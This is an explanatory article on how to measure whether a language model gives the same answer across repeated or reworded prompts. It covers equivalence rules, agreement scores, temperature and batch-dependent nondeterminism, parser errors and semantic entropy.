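# Measuring whether a language model gives the same answer when its wording changes from run to run

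## What it means for two runs to give the same answer

A large language model is a program that writes text, and its output for a given prompt usually changes from one request to the next. To find out how dependable a model is, researchers send it the same prompt several times and compare the outputs. Each output, produced in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones, is called a run. To compare runs, researchers must decide when two outputs count as the same answer and which number to use to express how often they do. For example, five outputs that share a meaning but are all worded differently score 0% if the wording must match and 100% if only the meaning must match.

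The variation comes mainly from sampling. At each step the model gives every token (a word or a fragment of one) a numerical score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The software divides each score by the temperature before computing the probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and at temperature 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, but in practice even a setting of zero does not guarantee identical text. A single different token changes the probabilities of everything after it, so two runs can diverge within a few words.

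Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) report in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* that the OpenAI and Google APIs accept temperatures from 0 to 2, with a default of 1. Experimenters cannot always choose the value. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

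### Why exact text is usually the wrong unit

The simplest comparison is whether two outputs match character for character. Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs reliable?*, applied it to clinical notes. They gave 12 models transcripts of 112 role-played medical consultations and had each model write ten notes per transcript from an identical prompt, at temperature zero. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the median share of identical pairs was 0%. The same notes scored about 97 out of 100 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

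The 97 is an average similarity score, not the percentage of pairs that had the same meaning. Notes by the models and notes by human experts on the same consultation scored between 80 and 87, so only scores near the top of the scale separate good agreement from ordinary resemblance. Still, the exact-text score of zero exaggerates the disagreement.

Two outputs can also have similar wording but give different answers. "The meeting starts at 3:30 pm" and "The meeting starts at 4 pm" share nearly all their characters, but someone who acts on the second will arrive half an hour later than someone who acts on the first. Comparing exact text is right when the next step depends on every character, for example when other software looks up the output in a list of stored strings.

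### Repeating, rewording and being correct

Repeating a prompt shows how much the output varies when the input stays fixed, while rewording it shows how much the output depends on the phrasing. Dalla Pria and colleagues call these two properties repeatability and reproducibility, and Carandang and colleagues call them intra-prompt and inter-prompt stability. The literature does not always separate the two. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, list sensitivity to prompt variations and consistency of outputs as separate dimensions of robustness, but their description of output consistency also includes different answers to a slightly rephrased question.

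To isolate the effect of rewording, a test should remove as much sampling randomness as possible. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took questions from four benchmarks, generated paraphrases that passed checks for unchanged meaning, and collected answers from 13 models with deterministic decoding, which always picks the likeliest token. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but for some models, paraphrasing switched the answers to up to 23% of questions between correct and incorrect. A model that always gives the same answer to the same phrasing can therefore still depend heavily on how a question is phrased.

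Variation from repeating a question and variation from rewording it are hard to compare, even within one study. Dalla Pria and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, 30 times each, and then did the same with five reformulations of every question. Their repeatability score compares individual answers with one another. Their reproducibility score first averages the 30 answers to each reformulation, as lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and then compares the five averages. Averaging cancels much of the run-to-run variation, so the two scores are not directly comparable. GPT-5 scored higher for reproducibility than for repeatability, and the averaging is a simpler explanation for this than the idea that rewording a question changes the answer less than repeating it does.

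A model can give the same answer on every run and still be wrong. In the clinical-note experiment, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, wrote the same note character for character in the median case, but its notes were the furthest from the experts' of all 12 models. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) separately reports how often a model gives its most frequent answer over 20 runs and how often it gives the right answer.

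Consistency and correctness are nonetheless related. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested the common assumption that a correct output resembles a model's other outputs more than an incorrect one does. They found that it often holds across eight datasets of question answering, summarisation and database queries. It fails when a model repeats the same mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original. As models grew larger, the number of inconsistent errors fell sharply, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A detector that relied on variation between samples separated inconsistent errors from correct answers well. On self-consistent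 errors it did about as well as guessing or worse, almost unavoidably, because such errors produce no variation to detect. High consistency is therefore some evidence, on average, that an answer is correct, but it does very little to rule out an error that the model makes every time.

### Equivalence rules and answer classes

An equivalence rule is the stated test by which two outputs count as the same answer. It has to meet three requirements:

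- **Reflexive:** every output matches itself.
- **Symmetric:** if output A matches output B, then B matches A.
- **Transitive:** if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C.

A rule that meets all three sorts the runs into groups, with every run in exactly one group. These groups are the answer classes.

Practical rules for matching answers tend not to be transitive. Suppose two meeting times match if they are within ten minutes of each other. Then 3:30 matches 3:38, and 3:38 matches 3:46, but 3:30 does not match 3:46, so no sorting into classes is consistent with all three comparisons. A cutoff on a similarity score has the same problem. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.664 between eight runs of one prompt. This is a usable measure of closeness, but counting every pair above 0.7 as the same would not in general produce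 answer classes.

One solution is to convert each output into a standard label and compare the labels. Label equality always meets the three requirements. Faghih and colleagues do this for mathematics, where 0.25 and 1/4 receive the same label. For factual questions they use only the labels correct, incorrect and not attempted. These labels suit a study of changes in correctness, but they would be a poor measure of consistency in general, because a model that named a different wrong city in each of five runs would count as perfectly consistent.

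The right rule depends on what happens to the answer next. Two outputs are functionally equivalent if they have the same effect for the use in question, whatever their wording. To a person reading a message, "15:30" and "half past three in the afternoon" are the same answer. To a calendar program that expects a time in the form HH:MM, the first is a valid entry and the second is an error. Suppose five runs answer the question "When does the meeting start?":

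| Run | Reply | Meaning | Effect on a program that expects HH:MM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The meeting starts at 3:30 pm. | 3:30 pm | Error |
| 2 | 15:30 | 3:30 pm | Accepted |
| 3 | It begins at half past three in the afternoon. | 3:30 pm | Error |
| 4 | Start time: 3.30 p.m. | 3:30 pm | Error |
| 5 | The meeting starts at 4 pm. | 4 pm | Error |

Grouping the runs by exact text gives five classes of one run each. Grouping them by meaning gives two classes, runs 1 to 4 and run 5. Grouping them by effect on the program also gives two, but run 2 is alone and the other four are together. The class sizes are four and one in both cases, so every score based on class sizes is the same for the reader and the program, even though the most common answer is a failure for the program.

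Longer outputs make it more obvious that whether two answers count as the same depends on how they are used. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) compares ten reports that a research system wrote from one identical prompt. For a typical pair, the people, organisations and other named items that appeared in both reports made up 12% of all those that appeared in either. For cited web addresses, the figure was just over 1%. Someone checking the sources would regard these as ten different reports. The reports might still support the same decision, but the overlap of names and links doesn't measure that.

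Studies that reword prompts need a rule for which prompts are equivalent, as well as one for outputs. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly separates the test that a model's confidence should stay the same across equivalent prompts from the test that it should stay the same across equivalent responses. A study that never changes the prompt needs only the rule for outputs.

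A looser rule for counting two answers as the same can raise a model's consistency score but never lower it, because merging two answer classes adds matching pairs and removes none. A consistency score therefore means little without the rule, and two scores can be compared only if they were computed with comparable rules.

### Five scores

Once the rule has sorted the runs into classes, the scores depend only on the class sizes. Let n be the number of runs, K the number of classes that appear, and nₖ the number of runs in class k. The table shows five scores for the meeting example.

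| Score | Formula | By exact text | By meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs agree | Yes if K = 1, otherwise no | No | No |
| Pairwise agreement | Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (n(n − 1)) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Largest observed share | max nₖ / n | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Number of classes | K | 5 | 2 |
| Entropy, in nats | −Σ (nₖ/n) ln(nₖ/n) | 1.61 | 0.50 |

**All runs agree** is the strictest score. Its average over many questions is the total agreement rate. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which puts models in simulated crises, uses it over five runs. All five gave the same answer on 43% of the prompts about escalation, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. In the meeting example, the score is "no" under both rules, even though four of the five replies mean the same thing. Total agreement also becomes less likely with more runs. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with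 probability 0.2, five runs all agree about 33% of the time and ten runs only about 11%, so total agreement rates from different numbers of runs are not comparable.

**Pairwise agreement** is the share of all pairs of runs that fall in the same class. Five runs make ten pairs. The four runs that mean 3:30 pm make six matching pairs, and the run that answered 4 pm matches none of them, so the agreement is 6/10. The formula in the table counts each pair twice, in both the numerator and the denominator, and gives 12/20. The same expression is the agreement term for a single item in Fleiss's kappa, a 1971 statistic for agreement between human raters, with runs in place of raters. Kappa then subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and such corrections can mislead when nearly all answers are alike. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* reports low values of a related statistic, Krippendorff's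 alpha, on prompts about nuclear proliferation, although every model gave the same answer in every run on at least 97% of them.

Pairwise agreement is an unbiased estimate of the probability that two independent runs match, for any n of at least 2. If pₖ is the true probability that a run falls in class k, the probability of a match is Σ pₖ². This is the same for every pair of runs, so it is also the expected value of the average over all pairs. Ecologists know the formula as an estimate of species diversity, and Tiffeau-Mayer (2023), in *Unbiased estimation of sampling variance for Simpson's diversity index*, traces the proof that it is unbiased to Edward Simpson in 1949. One minus the expected pairwise agreement is the non-replicability, the probability that two independent runs give different answers.

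Squaring the observed shares and adding them up overestimates the chance that two runs agree, because it counts each run as matching itself. In the meeting example, this gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 instead of 0.6. This is a plug-in estimate, meaning that it treats observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. *Covering the Pauli Observables* (2026), a paper on quantum measurement that needs the same quantity, gives the average excess as (1 − Σ pₖ²)/n, which is noticeable when there are few runs.

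An unbiased estimate of pairwise agreement can still be imprecise. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, its expected pairwise agreement is 0.68. But five runs can only produce an agreement of 1, 0.6 or 0.4, with probabilities of 0.328, 0.416 and 0.256. The average agreement, weighted by these probabilities, is exactly 0.68.

**The largest observed share** is a common score and the easiest to explain. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses it over five runs, and *LUMOS* (2026) uses it over eleven answers to multiple-choice questions. The score estimates the modal share, which is the probability that a run gives the model's most common answer. It tends to be too high in small samples because whichever answer happens to lead in the sample is counted as the most common one.

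When a model is queried only a few times, the largest share (the fraction of runs that give the most common answer) can be high by chance. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) queried models ten times per condition about moral judgements in healthcare and found median largest shares between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. It compares these with chance baselines of 20% for a five-point scale and 14% for a seven-point scale. But ten answers on a seven-point scale must include at least two alike, so the largest share cannot fall below 20%. On a five-point scale, random picking would produce an average largest share of about 38%. The models were still well above chance, but by less than the stated baselines suggest.

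**The number of classes** is how many different answers appeared. It doesn't depend on how often each answer appeared, so five replies split four to one and five replies split three to two both give two classes. The number can't fall as more runs are added.

**Entropy** measures how widely the runs spread over the classes. It is zero when all runs agree and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n runs differ. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. Gates (2026) notes in *Finite-Resolution Information from Collision Statistics* that the plug-in formula in the table underestimates entropy on average in small samples. When the classes group outputs by meaning, the score is called semantic entropy.

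These scores can rank models differently. Suppose one model's six runs split three and three between two answers, while another's split four, one and one between three answers. Pairwise agreement is 0.4 for both. The second model is more consistent by largest share (0.67 against 0.5), but the first is more consistent by entropy (0.69 nats against 0.87, where lower means more consistent). Gates proves that, in general, the chance of a match between two draws does not determine the entropy. The largest share matters most to someone who plans to take a majority vote, while someone who will use a single output and wants to know whether a colleague would get the same one needs pairwise agreement.

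When no rule sorts outputs cleanly into classes, researchers can instead average a graded similarity over all pairs of outputs. Dalla Pria and colleagues do this with the 435 pairs from 30 runs. If the similarity is 1 for outputs in the same class and 0 otherwise, this average equals the pairwise agreement. How to read a graded average depends on its scale. The mean scores in that study, 0.93 to 0.97, were calculated after rescaling similarities from a range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1, so two texts with a raw similarity of zero would still score 0.5.

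### What makes runs independent

The probability statements above assume that runs are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which the experimenter has to arrange. Each run needs a fresh session, because an earlier answer left in the context becomes part of the next prompt. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* opened a new context window for each of its eight runs for this reason. Chat products that store notes about a user between conversations can break independence less visibly, so the experimenter has to switch that memory off.

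Stored responses can also distort the score. Some systems save the answer to a prompt and return the saved copy when the same prompt arrives again, so every run matches perfectly even if the model would have given different answers.

The model version and settings must also stay fixed. A provider can update a model without changing its name, and an update halfway through an experiment would look like inconsistency in a single model. This is more likely in long experiments, such as the one by Carandang and colleagues, who needed about 36 hours to generate their notes. Mixing settings causes a milder version of the problem. *LUMOS* uses eleven answers per question, ten sampled randomly at temperature 1 and one generated by always taking the most likely token, so the answers do not all come from the same distribution. When a system searches the web, its answers may also change because the search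 results differ between runs.

Even when five runs are well isolated, the ten pairs they make provide less evidence than ten independent pairs would. Each run appears in four of the pairs, so one unusual output lowers the agreement in all four.

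## Multiple-choice answers at temperature zero

Equivalence is simplest to judge for multiple-choice questions, where two runs give the same answer if the model chooses the same letter in both. Setting the temperature to zero should also remove the random draw, so one might expect the same letter on every run.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, tested this expectation on five models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B. They took four tasks from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and four from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks. Each task had 100 to 282 questions. They ran each model on every task ten times zero-shot, with only the question in the prompt, and ten times few-shot, with three or five solved examples before the question. They set the temperature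 to 0, fixed the random seed and sent all requests through commercial APIs in February 2025.

The total agreement rate has two versions. TARr@N is the percentage of questions on which all N runs return exactly the same raw text. TARa@N is the percentage on which a parser, a small program that finds the chosen letter, extracts the same answer from all N replies. For example, "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" agree only under TARa@N.

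The table shows four of their few-shot results.

| Model and task | Same answer in all ten runs (TARa@10) | Same text in all ten runs (TARr@10) | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, navigation | 99.6% | 46.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 50.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 89.0% | 76.0% | 38.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 7.0% | 0.0% | 31.5% |

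All five models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how consistent a model from late 2026 would be. They do show that a temperature of zero does not guarantee the same answer on every run, and that the gap between the two scores can be large.

In the navigation task, the model must decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, so each question has only two options. GPT-4o nearly always chose the right one. The wording of its responses changed between runs on more than half of the 250 questions, but its answer changed on only one. In college mathematics, its answer changed on half of the questions.

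Most of those changes affected correctness. GPT-4o answered 44% of the mathematics questions correctly in all ten runs and 88% correctly in at least one, so it got a further 44% right in some runs and wrong in others. Its answer varied on 50% of the questions, so it must have switched between wrong answers on 6%. The accuracy of a whole run varied much less, by at most about 15 percentage points in any of the study's conditions, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

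In mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo was far more consistent than GPT-4o but far less accurate. Output length may partly explain the difference in consistency. Across the study, models that wrote longer replies had lower agreement in both text and answers, and each additional token is another chance for two runs to diverge. Atil and colleagues suggest limiting the length of replies to make them more stable. But a correlation across models and tasks does not show that shorter replies would help on a given task, and a model that needs to work through a calculation might become less accurate.

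### Why the text changes without a random draw

Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause, because they could not inspect the providers' servers. One clue was that the smaller Llama model gave identical results every time when they ran it on their own graphics processors without the usual techniques for speeding it up.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He, gives a fuller explanation, which starts with rounding. A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect either. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

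The order of addition depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests that the server processes together. With a large batch, each core of the graphics processor can add up all the numbers for its own part of the work. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and combine the partial sums. This is faster, but it changes the order of addition.

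The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so the same prompt can produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. This usually doesn't change the output. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from a different text. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls random draws, not rounding.

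Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation a single user sees in ordinary text generation to changes in other users' requests. It rejects the common explanation that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order and the numbers are added as they arrive. Its article shows that one large matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gives exactly the same result every time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would also return the same outputs.

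To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts. The most common appeared 78 times, so two randomly chosen runs matched less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". These answers don't contradict each other, because Queens is part of New York City.

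The lab then replaced the relevant kernels, the small programs that run the calculations on the graphics processor, with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, at least for this model and server software, because removing the proposed cause removed all the variation.

The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen3 model on one graphics processor, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 1.6 times as long as the standard software. The lab had not put much effort into optimising the new kernels, so more optimisation could make them faster.

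Rounding matters most when no answer has a probability close to 1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between repeated calculations on several types of graphics processor. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. This fits GPT-4o's results, where the answers stayed almost fixed on a task that was easy for it and changed often on one that was hard.

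### Identical text does not mean a stable answer

With batch-invariant kernels, a model can return the same text 1,000 times. This shows that the calculation is repeatable in that setup, but not that the model gives its answer a much higher probability than the other options.

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.51 and option B a probability of 0.49. At temperature zero it chooses A every time, as it would if A had a probability of 0.99. At temperature 1, two independent runs would agree only about half the time, since 0.51² + 0.49² is roughly 0.50. A perfect consistency score at temperature zero therefore cannot distinguish a near-tie from a strong preference. It also doesn't show that a product using the same model at a higher temperature will answer consistently.

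*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a model refuses a request, a task that, like multiple choice, has few possible outcomes. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the verdict from five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the single run is one of the five.

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions with sampling switched on, repeating each question ten times at each of the temperatures 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They counted a question as consistently answered if at least nine of the ten runs chose the same letter. The table gives the percentage of questions answered consistently on MMLU-Redux, a re-checked selection of MMLU questions with four options each.

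| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Mixtral-8x7B Instruct | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |

The three small models reached 53% to 79% at their best temperature, and the three medium-sized ones reached 96% to 99%. Something besides size probably contributes to this gap, since the two versions of Llama 3 8B are the same size but the one trained further to follow instructions was much more consistent. The medium-sized models may also have seen more of the benchmark's questions during training, as Pinhanez and colleagues acknowledge.

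Average accuracy barely reflects this inconsistency, because a benchmark score can stay almost the same between runs while individual answers change. At temperature 0.7, Llama 3 8B answered just a quarter of the questions consistently, but the standard deviation of its accuracy between runs was only half a percentage point.

The team also used MedQA, a set of 1,273 five-option medical exam questions, but tested only small models on it. On average, the models answered 64% of the questions consistently at temperature 0.3, 42% at 0.7 and 35% at 1.0. One model with additional medical training reached 96% at the lowest temperature, so a small model can be highly consistent in a subject it has trained for. Another medical model, BioMistral 7B, answered 75% of the questions consistently, but only about a third of those answers were correct.

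Mixtral-8x7B Instruct appears in both studies. It answered 99% of the MMLU-Redux questions consistently at temperature 0.3, but its total agreement rate in college mathematics was only 7% at temperature zero. The studies differ in subject, definition of consistency and reply format. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, a longer version of their paper, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) explain that they told the models to put the letter first and that they cut off most replies after three tokens. Their models therefore had to choose almost immediately, with little room to diverge beforehand.

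### Models that do not accept temperature zero

Many newer models don't let the user set the temperature, especially reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, requested temperature zero from 38 models and reported that OpenAI's own API rejects the setting for the company's reasoning models. OpenRouter accepts the same request but silently drops the setting. DeepSeek R1 accepts the setting, but it has no effect.

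An experimenter who doesn't check may therefore believe that a model ran at temperature zero when it ran at its default. Akimitsu asked each model 60 economics problems, in four versions and five times each, and compared the final answers. For models that apply the temperature setting, the consistency score measures the variation that remains at temperature zero. For the others, it also includes variation from ordinary sampling. Akimitsu argues that both scores are meaningful, because in either case they show whether the model reliably gives one answer. That is reasonable for someone choosing a product to use as supplied, but it is a weaker basis for ranking the models, since running at the default temperature made the test harder for some of them.

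In *M-GATE*, a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) leave out the temperature setting if a model doesn't accept zero, and mark the result with an asterisk. They also run every model three times at its default temperature on the grammar task, where the model answers yes or no.

For four of the five models tested at both temperature zero and the default temperature, grammar accuracy at the two settings was equivalent to within five percentage points. For the fifth, DeepSeek V4 Flash, accuracy was 3.4 points lower at the default, and the uncertainty was too large to rule out a difference of more than five points. These results support using either setting to measure accuracy. They don't show that individual answers are equally consistent, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

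When a model has no temperature setting, the practical solution is to repeat the prompt at the default and report that the default was used. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran the same task three times on GPT-5 because there was no way to reduce the model's randomness.

### Total agreement falls as runs are added

The probability that all N runs agree is Σ pₖᴺ, where pₖ is the probability that a run gives answer k. This falls as N grows unless one answer has a probability of 1, so TARa@10 from one study is not comparable with TARa@5 from another. Expected pairwise agreement is Σ pₖ² for any N.

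| Probabilities of the two answers | All 2 runs agree | All 5 runs agree | All 10 runs agree | Expected pairwise agreement at any N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.58 |

In the middle row, the model's behaviour stays the same, but reported agreement would be 82% in a study with two runs and 35% in one with ten.

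Pinhanez and colleagues call the nine-out-of-ten rule 0.99-consistency, because a model that gives one answer with probability 0.99 will almost always pass. But a model that gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1 also passes about 74% of the time, so passing does not establish a probability of 0.99.

No general formula converts a published rate from one N to another. Suppose all ten runs agree on 50% of the questions, as they did for GPT-4o in college mathematics. If the model never changes its answer on half of the questions and changes it constantly on the rest, five runs would also agree on about 50%. If it instead gives its main answer with probability 0.933 on every question, five runs would agree on about 71%.

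Researchers who publish the individual answers avoid this problem, because others can recalculate the rate for any smaller number of runs. If nₖ of the N runs gave answer k, the share of possible groups of m runs in which every answer is the same is Σ C(nₖ, m) / C(N, m), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If ten runs split nine to one, the formula gives 0.8 for groups of two (the pairwise agreement), 0.5 for groups of five and 0 for all ten.

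The same multiplication applies to software that calls a model several times in a row. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, an earlier version of their study, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) give the example of a dialogue system with four classification steps, each 95% stable. If the steps vary independently, all four are stable only about 81% of the time, before counting ordinary mistakes.

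### Errors made by the answer parser

Comparing two answer letters is exact, but a program first has to extract the letter from each reply. If it misreads a reply, it can record a disagreement when the answers were the same, or miss a real one.

Total agreement is particularly sensitive to the first kind of error. Suppose a model chooses B in all ten runs, in varying words, and the parser has an independent 1% chance of misreading each reply. All ten readings will be B only about 90% of the time, though expected pairwise agreement will still be about 98%.

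Atil and colleagues warn that their parser contains many hard-coded rules, and one of their results looks like an error in the parser or the table. On a task about humorous changes to the names of bands and films, GPT-3.5 Turbo has a zero-shot agreement rate of 97.2% for raw text but 95.6% for answers, a gap of four of the 250 questions. Ten identical texts contain the same letter, so agreement on answers can't be lower than agreement on text if the parser treats identical texts the same way.

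A parser also needs a rule for replies with no readable answer. If it gives them all the same label, ten unreadable replies count as perfect agreement. This may have happened in the MedQA experiment, where the original Llama 7B, a 2023 model, answered 20% of the questions consistently at temperature 0.3 but got essentially none of those right. Random guessing among five options would get about a fifth of them right, so the most likely explanation is that the parser gave unreadable replies their own label, which could never match the correct answer.

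Burkert and colleagues use a more careful procedure for yes-or-no questions. A parser checks whether the reply begins with "yes" or "no". If it doesn't, a second language model, which sees only the reply, decides which of the two it means. Fewer than 2% of replies needed this step, and the team found no mistakes when they reviewed about 50 of them per language. Fewer than 0.03% of replies still could not be classified, all of them empty, and these were scored as incorrect. That is sensible for measuring accuracy, but a separate class for unreadable replies would be better for measuring consistency, because otherwise an empty reply would count as the same answer as a wrong one.

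A study's parser should also accept only the reply formats that the software receiving the replies will accept. If that software accepts only a single character, "The answer is B" is an error, and a parser that accepts it can overstate how often two runs are functionally equivalent.

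## Free-text answers grouped by meaning

A free-text answer has no option letter for a parser to extract, so researchers need another way to test whether two answers mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same class if each entails the other, and semantic entropy is the entropy over these classes.

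The comparison includes the question, because a short answer often means little without it. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other as replies to "What is the capital of France?", but "Paris" by itself is not a statement and entails nothing.

To check entailment, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a comparatively small language model further trained on labelled sentence pairs. It takes the question with one answer, followed by the question with the other, and labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. A second check swaps the order, and the two answers count as having the same meaning only if both checks return entailment.

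### Sorting answers into classes

Kuhn and colleagues build the classes with a greedy algorithm, which never goes back to revise an earlier assignment:

1. Put the first answer in a class of its own.
2. Compare the next answer, in both directions, with the first member of each existing class.
3. If it matches one of them, add it to that class and stop comparing.
4. If it matches none of them, start a new class.
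5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no answers are left.

The published pseudocode leaves out the instruction to stop after a match, so a literal implementation puts each matched answer in an existing class and also creates a new class for it.

Suppose a model answers the question "In which city was Handel born?" five times:

| Run | Answer | Result of the comparisons | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Halle. | None needed | A |
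| 2 | He was born in Halle. | Matches run 1 | A |
| 3 | Hamburg. | Does not match run 1 | B |
| 4 | Halle, Germany. | Matches neither run 1 nor run 3 | C |
| 5 | It was Halle. | Matches run 1 | A |

Run 4 gets its own class because "Halle" does not strictly entail "Halle, Germany", since Belgium also has a town called Halle. The class sizes are three, one and one, which gives an entropy of 0.95 nats and a pairwise agreement of 0.3. Someone who only wanted the name of the city would put run 4 in class A, which would give an entropy of 0.50 nats and a pairwise agreement of 0.6.

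### Probabilities or counts

The original version of semantic entropy uses the probability that the model gave to each answer. The probability of a class, p(c), is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, and the score is the entropy of these sums:

Semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94 nats. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, leaves classes with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

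Researchers see only a sample of the possible answers, so they have to estimate the entropy. The formula printed by Kuhn and colleagues averages −ln p(c) over the classes found, counting each class once. Applied literally to the Paris example, it would give 1.20 nats instead of 0.33, because London would count as much as Paris. Later papers avoid this by rescaling the probabilities of the sampled answers to add up to 1 and then applying the entropy formula.

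Many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities. For such models, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a discrete version that replaces p(c) with the share of runs in the class. This is the plug-in entropy used for Handel's birthplace above. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that counts also avoid the problems that arise when answers differ in length. A long answer has a low probability simply because it contains more tokens.

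McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that counts and probabilities gave nearly identical class distributions on average, so little seems to be lost by counting. Their paper, *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, is mainly about correcting the entropy for answers that have not yet appeared.

### What the first tests established

Kuhn and colleagues designed semantic entropy to predict wrong answers. They had the 30-billion-parameter model OPT answer 8,000 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA, ten times each. The ten answers fell into 3.89 groups by meaning on average when the model's main answer was wrong, and 1.89 when it was right. When a wrong answer and a right one were picked at random, the wrong one had higher semantic entropy 83% of the time. This probability is called the AUROC, and guessing would score 50%.

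A rule can get a good AUROC even if it splits too many answers into separate classes, as long as it splits wrong answers more often than right ones. Kuhn and colleagues therefore checked the classes by labelling 300 examples by hand for each of two datasets. The entailment check matched these labels on 92.7% of examples for TriviaQA and about 95% for CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage.

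These figures apply to short, well-formed answers. At a temperature of 1.5, OPT often produced nonsensical strings of words, and the check was right in only 61 of 100 cases. Differences in measured consistency between temperatures may therefore partly reflect differences in the check's error rate.

### When the order of comparison matters

Strict entailment is transitive, but the judgements of a classifier or a language model may not be. Suppose a model is asked "When did the factory close?" in three runs and answers "around 1990", "in the early 1990s" and "in 1993". A lenient judge might match the first answer with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third.

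The greedy algorithm then gives different classes depending on which answer comes first:

| First answer | Classes | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1990 | {around 1990, early 1990s}, {1993} | 0.33 |
| Early 1990s | All three together | 1 |
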